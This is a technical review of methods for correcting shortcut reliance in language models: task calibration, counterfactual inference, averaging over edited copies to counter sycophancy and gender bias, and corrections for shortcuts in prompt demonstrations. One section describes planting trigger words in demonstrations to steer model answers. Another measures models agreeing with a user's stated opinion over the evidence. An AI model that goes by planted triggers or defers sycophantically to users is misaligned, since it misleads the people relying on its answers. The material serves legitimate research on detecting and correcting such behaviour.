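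Removing the premise also makes the input unfamiliar. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, point out that a match between the full and partial answers may therefore reflect how the model behaves on strange inputs. They instead replace the premise with one from another item chosen at random, which nearly always makes "neutral" the right answer, and count how many of the model's non-neutral answers change. Across ten datasets, reliance on one part of the input depended mainly on the data. With more demonstrations, GPT-3 became more accurate but changed its answers less often.

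A preference based on the hypothesis also doesn't have to decide a model's final answer. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) took items that a partial-input classifier gets right and edited the context so that the correct label changed. Models trained on the full input could still follow the context, despite the strong cues in the rest of the item.

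Removing text can also create a label bias that the model doesn't have on the full input. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed all nouns, Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer to 96–99% of the items in three NLI datasets, compared with 51–64% for the most common answer on intact items. Deleting a whole premise may have a similar effect. If so, the division corrects for a bias that didn't affect the original answer.

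A side experiment by Li and colleagues casts more doubt on using partial answers as the bias expert. They corrected the premise-only and hypothesis-only probabilities for label bias, combined them and used the result to predict the label. On MNLI, this was right 36.0% of the time with Mistral and 35.7% with Phi-3-mini, where guessing would be right about 33% of the time. The classifier that Gururangan and colleagues trained on hypotheses alone was right about 53% of the time. The prompted models' partial answers therefore seem to capture little of MNLI's best-known shortcut, though the premise-only probabilities may have masked some of it.

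### A model that handles missing text well

Li and colleagues' ideal for partial inputs conflicts with their formula. They think a model should answer "not entailment" whenever a text is missing. A model that does this might give "not entailment" 99% for each partial input and, correctly, 90% for a real pair without entailment. Dividing the full-input probabilities by the partial-input ones gives 0.90 / 0.99 ≈ 0.91 for "not entailment" and 0.10 / 0.01 = 10 for "entailment". Because the partial answers are identical, task calibration agrees with the division and changes a correct answer to a wrong one.

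The conflict arises because a hypothesis on its own can be read as two questions. One is whether the hypothesis follows from an empty premise, and the answer is no. The other is which label is most likely when there is a premise but the model isn't given it. The derivation from mutual information needs the answer to the second, but the prompt with a blank premise looks more like the first. The correction might therefore help less, or even do harm, in models that are better at detecting missing text.

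Li and colleagues describe a related failure on QNLI. The question was where in Fresno the Sunnyside neighbourhood is, and the sentence stated only that parts of it are within the city and much of it is a "county island". Phi-3-mini wrongly answered "true", meaning that the sentence contained the answer. It correctly answered "false" when given only the sentence or only the question, but task calibration kept the wrong answer. With two labels, task calibration always keeps the original answer when both partial answers favour the other label, because dividing by their probabilities only strengthens the original answer. Li and colleagues attribute about 5% of the model's original errors to such cases.

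### Results on 13 datasets

The main tests used Mistral-7B-Instruct and Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) without demonstrations. Task calibration did better than four earlier calibration methods on 12 of the 13 datasets with Mistral and on 10 with Phi-3-mini. The earlier methods all divide by the same numbers for every input, so the comparison on each dataset is with the best of four constant corrections.

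| Accuracy (%) | Test items | Mistral: uncorrected | Mistral: best constant | Mistral: task calibration | Phi-3: uncorrected | Phi-3: best constant | Phi-3: task calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 9,815 | 66.4 | 66.9 | 68.1 | 58.9 | 66.8 | 59.9 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 74.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 | 72.7 | 75.0 | 78.5 |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 8,000 | 58.4 | 61.6 | 63.0 | 79.9 | 81.8 | 83.0 |
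| IBM30K (stance) | 6,315 | 58.0 | 60.1 | 69.8 | 52.1 | 58.9 | 66.0 |
| CB (NLI) | 56 | 60.7 | 73.2 | 82.1 | 39.3 | 76.8 | 83.9 |

The largest gains are on CB, but it has only 56 test items, so Mistral's rise from 60.7% to 82.1% means 12 more correct answers. Across the other 12 datasets, Mistral's average published result rises from 60.4% to 62.0% with batch calibration and to 65.0% with task calibration. Phi-3-mini's rises from 58.8% to 63.6% and 65.7%, respectively. Batch calibration, which only removes each label's average score, therefore achieves about a third of task calibration's gain for Mistral and about 70% for Phi-3-mini.

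These are mostly ordinary benchmarks, so the rest of the gain doesn't have to come from removing shortcuts either. For example, Li and colleagues turned hate-speech detection into an entailment task by pairing every text with the claim "the text expresses hate speech." On one dataset, task calibration then raised Mistral's accuracy from 55.2% to 70.9%. But the claim is the same for every text, so the model's answer to the claim alone is constant, and that half of the correction only adjusts for ordinary label bias. The entailment wording had also made the task harder. When Mistral classified the texts directly, its accuracy was 63.6% without correction and 69.3% with batch calibration.

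Task calibration can leave a lot of label bias in place. On MNLI, it raised Phi-3-mini's accuracy by only one point, while domain-context calibration raised it by eight. The best result, 69.2%, came from applying batch calibration to all three sets of probabilities before applying task calibration.

The stance results on IBM30K are the best evidence that task calibration does something a constant correction cannot. On more than 6,000 items, it beat the best constant correction by 9.7 points with Mistral and 7.1 with Phi-3-mini. A plausible reason is that a cheerful text makes the model answer "favor" regardless of the topic, and the text-only run measures this effect separately for each text. But Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation by, for example, keeping the texts and reversing the topics.

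The correction costs two extra model runs per input, and it needs label probabilities from all three.

### Word overlap cannot be seen in either half

Some shortcuts depend on both texts together. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) gives an example from SNLI in which a premise that mentions a camera and a hypothesis about a crying boy together point to contradiction. A model given only the hypothesis can't detect this pattern. Word overlap is the same kind of shortcut, since measuring it requires both the premise and the hypothesis.

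Task calibration is therefore poorly suited to word overlap and could even strengthen this shortcut. If high overlap pushes the model toward entailment, it does so only when both texts are present, and the formula treats any effect that requires both texts as evidence from combining them.

Of the 13 datasets, PAWS is the closest to a test of this. The two sentences in each pair share most of their words, but many pairs differ in meaning because the words are in a different order. Task calibration gained 4.6 points there with Mistral and 3.1 with Phi-3-mini. Constant corrections alone gained 3.2 and 1.9 points, so most of the gain is probably unrelated to word overlap.

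There seems to be no published test of task calibration on HANS or on hard subsets of NLI data. Product-of-experts training does have such tests. In *UNMASK* (2026), for example, it raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 63.8%. A test of task calibration on HANS would need a suitably weak model. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), all the tested models with at least 3 billion parameters scored 89–94% on a sample of 300 HANS items. Two models with fewer than a billion parameters failed on one kind of item, getting only 16–21% right when the hypothesis was a clause of the premise that need not be true. (For example, "If the judge slept, the actor left" does not entail "The judge slept.") Models of that size would leave the most room for a correction to improve accuracy on HANS.

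### When half the input carries real evidence

Part of an input can be good evidence about the label, and dividing by the model's answer to that part removes this evidence along with the bias. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) describes a case where the two are hard to separate. Language models tend to favour entailment when the hypothesis uses more common words than the premise, and the paper explains why learning this pattern can improve inference. A sentence often entails a more general version of itself, and general words are usually more common than specific ones. For instance, "The spaniel sprinted" entails "The dog moved". A hypothesis with common, general words is therefore somewhat more likely to be true, even before anyone reads the premise.

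The problem is more obvious in stance detection. Yuan, Zhao and Qin (2022), in *Debiasing Stance Detection Models with Counterfactual Reasoning and Adversarial Bias Learning*, discuss a tweet that mocks Hillary Clinton over her deleted emails. A BERT model rightly labels it as against Clinton, but also labels it as against feminism and atheism, which the tweet doesn't mention. The tweet's hostile tone is a good cue for Clinton but a misleading one for the other two targets. The researchers subtract the effect of the text alone. They first train the part of the model that measures this effect to ignore features that help to tell whether the tweet mentions the target and whether it takes a stance at all, which is meant to leave only the bias. Someone who can only prompt a finished model can't do this training.

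The QNLI results suggest how often task calibration changes right answers to wrong ones. Li and colleagues report that it corrected 61% of Phi-3-mini's original errors. The model had been wrong on 27.3% of the items, so these corrections alone would have raised accuracy by almost 17 points, but it rose by only 5.8. Task calibration must therefore have changed right answers to wrong ones on about 11% of the items, or about 15% of those the model had originally got right. Possible causes include lost evidence and a misleading response to the missing text.

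Matton and colleagues change only the shortcut in the text, which avoids deleting good evidence but requires knowing what the shortcut is.

### The earlier form: counterfactual inference

Task calibration resembles an older approach called counterfactual inference, which subtracts what a trained model would predict if it had seen only the biased part of the input. *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to questions about images, where a model may answer "yellow" to any question about the colour of bananas. The method trains a main network together with a question-only network and an image-only network. Unlike product-of-experts training, it keeps the question-only network at test time. It computes the combined score twice, once normally and once with a constant in place of everything except the question, and subtracts the second score from the first.

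On VQA-CP v2, where the usual answers differ between training and testing, this raised one model's accuracy from 38.46% to 55.05%. Training the same networks but discarding the extra ones gave 48.27%, so the subtraction itself helped. Most of the gain over discarding them came from yes/no questions, where accuracy was 90.6% instead of 74.6%. On VQA v2, where the usual answers are similar in training and testing, accuracy fell from 63.10% without debiasing to 60.94%.

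With a plain product of experts, subtracting the bias expert's share would have achieved nothing extra, because it just gives back the main model. Niu and colleagues combine the scores non-linearly so that the question keeps some influence, because it also contains "good" context. For example, "what color" rightly limits the answer to colours.

The result depended heavily on the stand-in for missing information, much as contextual calibration depends on the choice of content-free input. Accuracy was 55.05% with the same constant for every answer, but fell to 38.06% with constants based on how common each answer was in training.

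Qian, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Inference for Text Classification Debiasing*, came closer to calibration because they left the training alone. They fine-tuned a classifier f in the usual way and changed only its output at test time:

corrected output = f(x) − λ₁ f(everything masked) − λ₂ f(main content masked)

The first subtraction removes label bias. The second is meant to remove bias from incidental words, which stay visible when the main content, identified by a summarization tool, is masked. If the outputs are logits, subtracting again amounts to dividing by the bias estimates raised to the powers λ₁ and λ₂. If they are probabilities, the result can be negative. *Extracting or Guessing?*, which uses the same kind of subtraction, replaces negative values with a small positive number and then applies temperature scaling to correct the model's confidence.

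The correction raised the average F1 score of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, from 68.55 to 69.82 across 11 datasets. More than half of this gain came from one finance dataset, and the score fell on two others. Qian and colleagues used labelled validation data to choose λ₁ and λ₂ from a range of −2 to 2. A negative value would add the bias instead of removing it, which could well work best on familiar data, where a shortcut helps. The gain is therefore weak evidence that the model relied less on shortcuts.

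More direct tests exist for NLI and fact-checking. *Debiasing NLU Models via Causal Intervention and Counterfactual Reasoning* (Tian et al., 2022) reports better results than earlier debiasing methods on datasets designed to expose known biases, with no loss on familiar data. But the method changes training as well as inference, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the subtraction.

When Qian and colleagues also included the subtraction in the training loss, its benefit disappeared, presumably because the network learned to compensate for it. As in product-of-experts training, the debiasing depends on using the bias term in training or inference, but not both.

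## What happens when calibration meets a shortcut that reverses?

On a test set where the shortcut is reversed, a model that relies on it ranks many inputs in the wrong order, and a constant correction cannot change that order. In October 2026, Matton and colleagues found that contextual and batch calibration left the ranking as bad as before. They improved the ranking from far below chance to above chance by averaging the model's answers over edited copies of each input, one copy per value of the shortcut. A small change to that average turns it into a product of experts.

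### Two tasks and their shortcuts

In the first task, the model decides whether a proposed solution to a maths problem is correct. A sentence at the end gives the user's opinion that the solution is correct or incorrect, or states that the user is unsure. The shortcut is to agree with the user, which is known as sycophancy. In the second task, the model decides whether a short biography describes an attorney or a paralegal, and the shortcut is to rely on the person's gender.

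Matton and colleagues tested six open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, both as released and after fine-tuning on data with a strong shortcut. In the fine-tuning data for the second task, 95% of the attorneys and 5% of the paralegals were men. For maths, 95% of the incorrect solutions and 5% of the correct ones came with the opinion "incorrect", with the rest split equally between the other two opinions.

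The reversed test set swaps these rates between the two labels. A matched set keeps the training rates, and a balanced set removes the association. All three use the same 2,600 solutions or 582 biographies, so a model that doesn't use the shortcut should score about the same on each.

### Constant corrections on the reversed set

Even without fine-tuning on this data, the models mostly repeated the user's opinion. Their average AUROC for maths was 0.948 on the matched set, 0.549 on the balanced set and 0.113 on the reversed set, where a correct solution outscored an incorrect one only about 11% of the time.

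Batch and contextual calibration also scored 0.113, as they must if they only move the cutoff. Batch calibration lowered accuracy from 27.8% to 15.9%, probably because label bias had been masking part of the shortcut's effect. Half of the solutions are correct, so a model that always gave the same label would be right half the time. When the correction removes a preference for one label, the answers depend more on the user's opinion, which is usually wrong on this set. Consistent with this explanation, ECE fell from 0.166 to 0.087 on the matched set and rose from 0.704 to 0.779 on the reversed set.

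Gender had much less influence on the models as released. Their AUROC for occupation was 0.762 on the reversed set, 0.789 on the balanced set and 0.814 on the matched set, so any method had little to correct.

### Averaging over edited copies

The method that Matton and colleagues propose is called counterfactual test-time augmentation. It has three steps:

1. An editor makes one copy of the text for each value of the shortcut, changing nothing else.
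2. The model gives label probabilities for each copy.
3. A weighted average of these probabilities becomes the answer.

For a yes/no label, an input x and shortcut values s, this gives

corrected probability of "yes" = Σₛ w(s) × p(yes | x edited to have value s)

where the weights w(s) sum to one. Two biographies that differ only in gender lead to the same pair of copies, and therefore to the same answer. The original gender can't affect the result unless the weights depend on it.

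The simplest choice is uniform weights. Another is to put all the weight on one supposedly neutral copy, such as a solution without any opinion. A third is to derive the weights from the model itself.

These are the results on the reversed sets without fine-tuning, averaged over the six models. Out-of-context prompting is an earlier method in which the model edits its own input.

| Method | Maths: AUROC | Maths: ECE | Occupation: AUROC | Occupation: ECE |
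|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.113 | 0.704 | 0.762 | 0.235 |
| Contextual calibration | 0.113 | 0.712 | 0.762 | 0.248 |
| Batch calibration | 0.113 | 0.779 | 0.762 | 0.225 |
| Out-of-context prompting | 0.552 | 0.242 | 0.777 | 0.214 |
| Uniform weights | 0.609 | 0.152 | 0.792 | 0.215 |
| Shortcut removed from the text | 0.619 | 0.363 | 0.785 | 0.218 |
| Model-based weights | 0.621 | 0.364 | 0.793 | 0.222 |

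Uniform averaging raised the maths AUROC from 0.113 to 0.609, which is still poor. Accuracy was 56.5%. With the opinion's influence removed, these small models have little ability to grade the solutions. For occupation, uniform averaging reached 0.792, about what the uncorrected models scored on the balanced set.

Deleting the opinion ranked the solutions about as well as averaging over all three opinions. Averaging had a much lower ECE, but this may be partly because averaging answers to opposite opinions tends to give a confidence near 50%, which is close to the model's 56% accuracy.

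### Out-of-context prompting

*Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* (Cotta and Maddison, 2024) had already proposed a method of this kind that needs no separate editor. The model first rewrites the text to hide the attribute, such as gender. It then rewrites the result to include a randomly chosen value of the attribute, and answers the question about the new text. The procedure usually runs three times, and the majority answer becomes the final one. Cotta and Maddison separate hiding from inserting because a model that swaps the attribute in one step may overlook subtle references to it.

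The rewriting prompts also include "secret information" that the new text must preserve, such as the fact that the biography is a nurse's. The aim is to make the distribution of answers independent of the attribute among texts that share this information. This is weaker than requiring the same answer for every pair of texts that differ only in the attribute. The two requirements are equivalent if the preserved information covers everything else that affects the answer.

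Cotta and Maddison tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B on nine combinations of task and attribute, for 27 cases in total. They measured bias as the largest gap between two groups in the rate of positive answers. Their method reduced bias in 23 cases, compared with 13 for asking the model to reason step by step and 14 for the best of six instructions to avoid bias. When GPT-3.5 Turbo judged whether comments were toxic, the gap between comments about Muslims and comments about Christians fell from 0.34 to 0.06. The F1 score changed by no more than 0.05 on average. Each estimate of bias is based on only 200 texts, so the number of cases that improved is better evidence than the size of any one gap.

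In the tests by Matton and colleagues, this method did better than constant calibration but worse than uniform averaging. Two disadvantages may explain the difference on maths. First, the small models had to rewrite the maths texts themselves, whereas the other method swapped the opinion sentence by a fixed rule. Second, the rewrites had to preserve the model's own first answer, which on this task mostly repeated the user's opinion, so they could reintroduce the shortcut. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

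### Which weights are best?

The aim is the probability of the label given only the relevant content. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) proved in *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* that, under the causal model they assume, this is the best predictor whose error stays the same however the shortcut's association with the label changes. They approach it during training by weighting examples so that shortcut and label look unrelated and by penalizing internal representations that reveal the shortcut. This requires training data with the shortcut labelled. The edited copies can be used to pursue the same target after training.

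In the earlier equation, the model's logit is the logit from the relevant content plus a shift λ(s). At a shortcut strength of 0.95, the shift toward "paralegal" is log(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.94 for a woman, which multiplies the odds by 19, and −2.94 for a man, which divides them by 19.

Take a biography whose content alone gives "paralegal" a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Edited to describe a woman, it has odds of 76 to 1, a probability of 98.7%. Edited to describe a man, it has odds of 4 to 19, a probability of 17.4%. Uniform averaging gives

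½ × 0.987 + ½ × 0.174 ≈ 0.58

which picks the right label but is too low. The optimal weight for each copy is the probability, in the training data, that a text with this content has that value of the shortcut. Here the content points to a paralegal with a probability of 80%, and 95% of paralegals and 5% of attorneys are women, so the weight for "woman" is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. Then

0.77 × 0.987 + 0.23 × 0.174 ≈ 0.80

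This recovers the content's own probability, apart from rounding, because averaging over the shortcut with these weights applies the law of total probability.

Uniform weights distort the probabilities but not the ranking. A biography whose content gives "paralegal" 99% would get 92% from uniform averaging. But if one biography's content favours "paralegal" more than another's, both of its copies score higher, so their average does too. Any weights that don't vary between inputs preserve the ranking in this way, so in theory they all reach the best AUROC available without the shortcut.

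The optimal weights depend on the training data, which users rarely have. Matton and colleagues estimate them from how probable the model finds each copy as a piece of text:

w(s) = p(text edited to s) / Σₖ p(text edited to k)

If nearly all paralegals in the training data were women, the "woman" copy of a paralegal's biography should be more probable. The estimate is right if the model's text probabilities match the training data and the copies don't differ in probability for reasons unrelated to the shortcut, such as an awkward rewrite.

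### Averaging the logits instead

Matton and colleagues average probabilities. Their equation also implies what would happen if one averaged logits, which they do not test. With K shortcut values and equal weights, the result is

(1/K) Σₛ [content + λ(s)] = content + (1/K) Σₛ λ(s)

where "content" stands for the logit from the relevant content. If the shifts add up to zero, they cancel and only the content remains. In the example, the two copies have odds of 76 and 4/19. Their product is 16, whose square root is 4, and odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of 80%. Equal weights on the logits therefore give the same answer as the optimal weights on the probabilities, without any need to know those weights.

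Averaging the log-probabilities of the two edited copies gives a product of experts. *Coupled Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2017) shows, for averages of several networks' outputs, that averaging log-probabilities is the same as taking the geometric mean of the probabilities. Each edited copy is one expert, and its probabilities enter the product with an exponent of ½.

The same calculation can be read as calibration with a separate divisor for each input. Suppose the original biography describes a woman and the model gives it odds of 76. Averaging the logits reduces the odds to 4, which is the same as dividing them by 19. This divisor is the square root of the ratio between the two copies' odds, √(76 ÷ (4/19)) = 19. It measures how strongly gender affects this particular model's output, which a bias expert trained on a dataset does not measure.

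In the maths task the shifts do not cancel. The shift is −2.94 for the opinion "incorrect" and +2.94 for each of the other two, so the average is about +0.98, which would raise a content probability of 80% to 91%. This error is a label bias that is the same for every input, so it does not change the ranking, and a constant correction could in principle remove it.

Averaging logits also has the practical weakness that one extreme answer can dominate the result. If a bad edit or an overconfident model produces 99.99% for one copy and 17.4% for the other, averaging the logits gives a probability of about 98%, while averaging the probabilities limits the extreme answer's influence and gives about 59%. *StableTTA* (2026), a study of image classifiers, notes that the two kinds of average can even produce different labels. Whether averaging logits would do better in the maths and occupation tasks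 is an open question.

### Choosing between uniform and model-based weights

Since the model-based weights can be badly wrong, Matton and colleagues use them only if a batch of unlabelled inputs passes three tests.

| Test | Use uniform weights if |
|---|---|
| Shortcut strength | changing the shortcut moves the average logit by less than 0.5 |
| Collapsed weights | one copy typically gets more than 80% of the weight |
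| Agreement | the weights have a rank correlation below 0.5 with the model's answers |

The first test checks whether weighting the copies could improve the result. If the copies get nearly the same answer, all weights give nearly the same result. The second test checks whether the weights favour one shortcut value regardless of the content, which can happen when edits in one direction read less naturally.

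The third follows from the example, where the optimal weight for "woman" was 0.77 when the content favoured "paralegal" at 80%. The weight would be 0.23 if the content favoured "attorney" at 80%, so good weights should rise and fall with the model's average logit over the copies. If they don't, the model's text probabilities and its answers probably reflect different associations.

The tests deliberately favour uniform weights, because switching to them unnecessarily only makes confidence less accurate, whereas wrong model-based weights can also spoil the ranking. Matton and colleagues fixed the thresholds before running the tests. Without fine-tuning, the procedure always chose uniform weights. On maths, this lowered AUROC by 0.012 but kept ECE at 0.152 instead of 0.364.

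### Fine-tuned models and balanced training

One form of fine-tuning trained the models to predict all the text, including the biography or solution, and the other trained them to predict only the label. The table gives AUROC on the reversed sets, with ECE in brackets. The last row shows a reference model fine-tuned the same way on data without the shortcut.

| Method | Maths, all text | Maths, label only | Occupation, all text | Occupation, label only |
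|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.062 (0.894) | 0.077 (0.893) | 0.271 (0.572) | 0.378 (0.506) |
| Batch calibration | 0.062 (0.895) | 0.077 (0.893) | 0.271 (0.581) | 0.378 (0.506) |
| Uniform weights | 0.700 (0.153) | 0.676 (0.155) | 0.913 (0.176) | 0.945 (0.151) |
| Model-based weights | 0.745 (0.141) | 0.654 (0.315) | 0.930 (0.051) | 0.814 (0.229) |
| Weights chosen by the tests | 0.725 (0.152) | 0.676 (0.155) | 0.930 (0.051) | 0.945 (0.151) |
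| Balanced training | 0.688 (0.132) | 0.791 (0.066) | 0.938 (0.067) | 0.945 (0.078) |

For occupation, the correction let models that had learned a strong gender shortcut rank biographies about as well as models that had never seen it. The model-based weights worked when training had covered all the text but failed when it had covered only the label. Their assumptions suggest this result, because only training on all the text teaches the model how often each shortcut value occurs with each kind of content.

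In one column, the correction beat balanced training. Matton and colleagues suspect that the model-based weights act as a second prediction of the label. In the training data, "I think this solution is incorrect" mostly followed incorrect solutions, so the probability of that sentence after a new solution helps predict whether the solution is wrong, in addition to the model's direct answer.

Maths with label-only training shows the opposite, with an AUROC of 0.676 after correction and 0.791 after balanced training. With the 95% shortcut, the models probably learned less about the solutions, and no correction of the output can make up for that. When the shortcut was milder, with the opinion "incorrect" attached to 75% of incorrect and 25% of correct training solutions, uniform averaging raised AUROC from 0.585 to 0.796, slightly above balanced training. It seems that the models still learned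 to grade solutions in this case, and the correction exposed this ability. The occupation results do not show this pattern. After label-only training, their corrected AUROC was lower at 75% (0.886) than at 95% (0.945), for no obvious reason.

Choosing a neutral copy is also difficult. In the maths data, the neutral-sounding opinion "unsure" came with 47.5% of the correct solutions and only 2.5% of the incorrect ones, so its shift was +2.94, as large as for the opinion "correct". Using only the "unsure" copy gave the all-text models the same AUROC as uniform averaging, 0.700, but an ECE of 0.447. Deleting the opinion gave an AUROC of 0.659, perhaps because the fine-tuned models had never seen a solution without one.

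### Calibrating separately for each shortcut value

Shortcut-conditioned calibration makes a separate estimate for each shortcut value. Its results range from among the best in the study to worse than no correction.

The batch version subtracts the average score of all test inputs with the same shortcut value. On the reversed occupation set, 276 of the 291 biographies about men describe paralegals, and 276 of the 291 about women describe attorneys. If content alone gave every paralegal a logit of 2 and every attorney a logit of −2, the average would be λ(man) + 1.79 for men and λ(woman) − 1.79 for women. Subtracting these averages would remove the shifts λ(man) and λ(woman), but it would leave a male paralegal with 0.21 and a female attorney with −0.21. The gap between typical members of the two occupations would shrink from 4 to about 0.4, and in real data ordinary variation would obscure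 much of it.

Unbalanced labels skew the average within each shortcut value, as they do in ordinary batch calibration. Without fine-tuning, the method lowered the occupation AUROC from 0.762 to 0.564 on the reversed set and from 0.814 to 0.568 on the matched set. It did not reduce performance on the balanced set, where it scored 0.791. On maths, it improved the score from 0.113 to 0.489, but only because the starting score was so far below chance.

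The content-free version avoids this problem because it doesn't average over test inputs. For occupation, Matton and colleagues wrote ten short biographies that reveal nothing about the person's work, each in a male and a female form. They then divided the model's answer for each input by its average answer for the biographies of the matching gender. That average is close to a bias expert made from a prompted model. After all-text fine-tuning, the method's AUROC was 0.933 on the reversed set, as good as any edited-copy method, but 0.886 on the balanced set and 0.804 on the matched one. The correction overshot, since the score is highest where the shortcut is reversed.

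For maths, the content-free input kept the original problem and the opinion but replaced the solution with a note. Dividing by the answer to this input barely helped the all-text models, whose AUROC rose from 0.062 to 0.111. Presumably the opinion affected their answer less when there was no solution to judge, so the estimate was much smaller than the real shift. Edited copies measure the shift on the actual input, which is probably why they did so much better.

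### The price on familiar data

All this helps only if the shortcut might stop working. On the matched maths set, where the user's opinion was still a good guide, uniform averaging lowered the AUROC of the models without fine-tuning from 0.948 to 0.609. For occupation, it lowered the AUROC of the all-text models from 0.988 to 0.912.

Any method that ignores the shortcut has this drawback. Balanced training with the all-text method scored only 0.707 on the matched maths set. Whether this is acceptable depends on the use. An employer may want to ignore gender even where it predicts occupation, but a user who says that a solution is wrong may have checked it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats deference to users as one case of a useful ability, revising an answer in light of new information, and warns that reducing sycophancy may make a model less responsive to its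 context in general. Edited copies carry less of this risk than changing the weights, because they neutralize one sentence and don't affect how the model responds to everything else, but they still discard a user's opinion when it is right.

### What the method requires

The user has to know the shortcut and list its possible values. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) try to relax this requirement in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*. They ask the model for an answer and an explanation, have a second model delete every part of the input that the explanation doesn't credit, and ask again. On multiple-choice questions with planted hints, this made the explanations match what influenced the answers much more closely. For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation between a concept's effect and how often the explanations credited it rose from 0.27 to 0.87. But Luo and colleagues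 measured the faithfulness of the explanations, not accuracy, and their method leaves in any shortcut that the explanation credits.

The method also needs a good editor. Swapping an opinion sentence is trivial, but changing gender throughout a biography required Claude Opus as editor, Claude Sonnet as judge and several automatic checks. The occupation results may also overstate how well the method works, because Matton and colleagues kept only the paralegal biographies that their editor could rewrite in male, female and gender-neutral versions. They used the same editor to build parts of the training and test sets. Word overlap in NLI would be harder to edit than either shortcut, since rewording a hypothesis to change the overlap can easily change its meaning.

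Each input needs one model run per shortcut value, plus the editing. Out-of-context prompting with three rounds needs six rewrites and three answers. The number of runs grows quickly when the shortcut has many values, such as every possible order of a list of options. Averaging over orders weights every order equally. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of models that read or judge several texts in one prompt, cautions that this averages a model's preferences rather than correcting them.

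Matton and colleagues' averaging method requires label probabilities, and the model-based weights also require the probability of the input text. Their theory covers only two labels and assumes that only the relationship between the shortcut and the label changes between training and use.

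## What works against shortcuts in the prompt's own examples?

The demonstrations in a prompt can create a shortcut when some feature of their texts happens to go with one label. A correction that shifts the output equally for every input can't remove this shortcut, and any estimate of its strength goes out of date as soon as the demonstrations change. But the user chooses the demonstrations, so they can often remove the cause instead of correcting the output. That is probably the better remedy for most shortcuts acquired from demonstrations, although the few tests of it are mostly old.

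### How a few examples create a shortcut

With so few demonstrations, accidental patterns are common. For example, a prompt might contain two positive and two negative reviews, and half of all reviews might have an irrelevant feature, such as an exclamation mark. The chance that both reviews with one label have the feature and both with the other label lack it is 2 × (½)⁴, or 1 in 8. With 20 such independent features, the chance that at least one matches the labels perfectly is 1 − (7/8)²⁰, or about 93%. With eight demonstrations, that chance drops to about 15%.

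For two labels and a prompt P, the earlier equation for a shortcut becomes

model's logit = logit from the relevant content + b(P) + λ_P(s)

where b(P) is the label bias under this prompt and λ_P(s) is the effect of a feature with value s. Another set of demonstrations changes both terms. Rerunning contextual calibration under the new prompt gives a new estimate of b(P). It doesn't give λ_P(s), because "N/A" contains no exclamation mark.

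### Planted trigger words

In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) deliberately put shortcuts in the prompt's examples. They chose a trigger and a target label, such as "positive", and added the trigger to the end of every demonstration with that label. A rule based on the trigger then fit the prompt as well as one based on the reviews' meaning. For testing, they added the trigger only to texts with a different label, so a model that followed the trigger would get them wrong. The main tests used four demonstrations and two kinds of trigger, a common word and the sentence "This is a shortcut."

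GPT2-large's accuracy on one set of film reviews fell from 63.5% to 22.0% with the trigger word. On another set, the accuracy of OPT-13B, the largest model in the study, fell from 96.0% to 75.4% with the trigger word and to 62.3% with the trigger sentence. Adding the trigger only to the demonstrations, or only to the test texts, mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, so the large drops came from the trigger's association with a label and not from its odd wording.

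In one side experiment with eight demonstrations, a trigger in just one of them did more harm than a trigger in four, so a shortcut doesn't have to be frequent to matter. In another, demonstrations that produced high accuracy on ordinary data gave no protection, so a user can't find the problem by checking ordinary accuracy. Tang and colleagues found that masking the prompt's words one at a time and measuring the effect made the trigger stand out, but they did not offer a way to stop the model from using it.

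### Are larger models more susceptible?

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts in the prompt. Averaging their published figures for the OPT models gives a less clear picture:

| Model | Classification, word trigger | Classification, sentence trigger | Extraction, word trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 8.8 | 29.6 | 11.5 |
| OPT-2.7B | 5.4 | 30.9 | 8.4 |
| OPT-6.7B | 9.4 | 29.5 | 6.5 |
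| OPT-13B | 18.9 | 32.9 | 4.7 |

The numbers are losses in percentage points, averaged over four classification datasets and two extraction datasets, where the model had to find a director's name or a departure date. The evidence for an effect of model size comes mostly from one model with one kind of trigger. The sentence trigger did about equal harm at every size, and the larger models lost less on extraction. The two GPT-2 models don't provide clear evidence either, because the smaller one did no better than guessing even without a trigger.

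Song and colleagues cite five studies, including this one, for the view that larger models are more prone to shortcuts. They suggest this is because larger models are better at learning new mappings from demonstrations, including unintended ones. This is plausible, but it leaves open whether a much stronger model would also be better at recognizing that a stray word is irrelevant.

The models in the trigger test are all long out of date, and no one seems to have published a repeat on models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest later study is *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (Schoch and Ji, 2025), which took the demonstrations for one label from the longest texts in a dataset and those for the other label from the shortest. Five models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, then did worse on test texts whose length didn't match the pattern. On one dataset, an average difference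 of about three words between the labels was enough to have this effect. Across four OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, size had no consistent effect.

Adding demonstrations had different effects in the two studies. The trigger sentence did less harm as Tang and colleagues added demonstrations, whereas the length bias generally appeared at around eight and then grew. Perhaps a model can detect a repeated string immediately but needs several examples to detect a difference in length. Adding more demonstrations is not a reliable fix if they all follow the same pattern.

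### In-context calibration

Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, propose a correction that uses the demonstrations themselves. They use "demonstration shortcut" to mean that the model relies on what the texts and labels meant in pretraining instead of learning the mapping that the demonstrations show, so the correction is not aimed at planted triggers.

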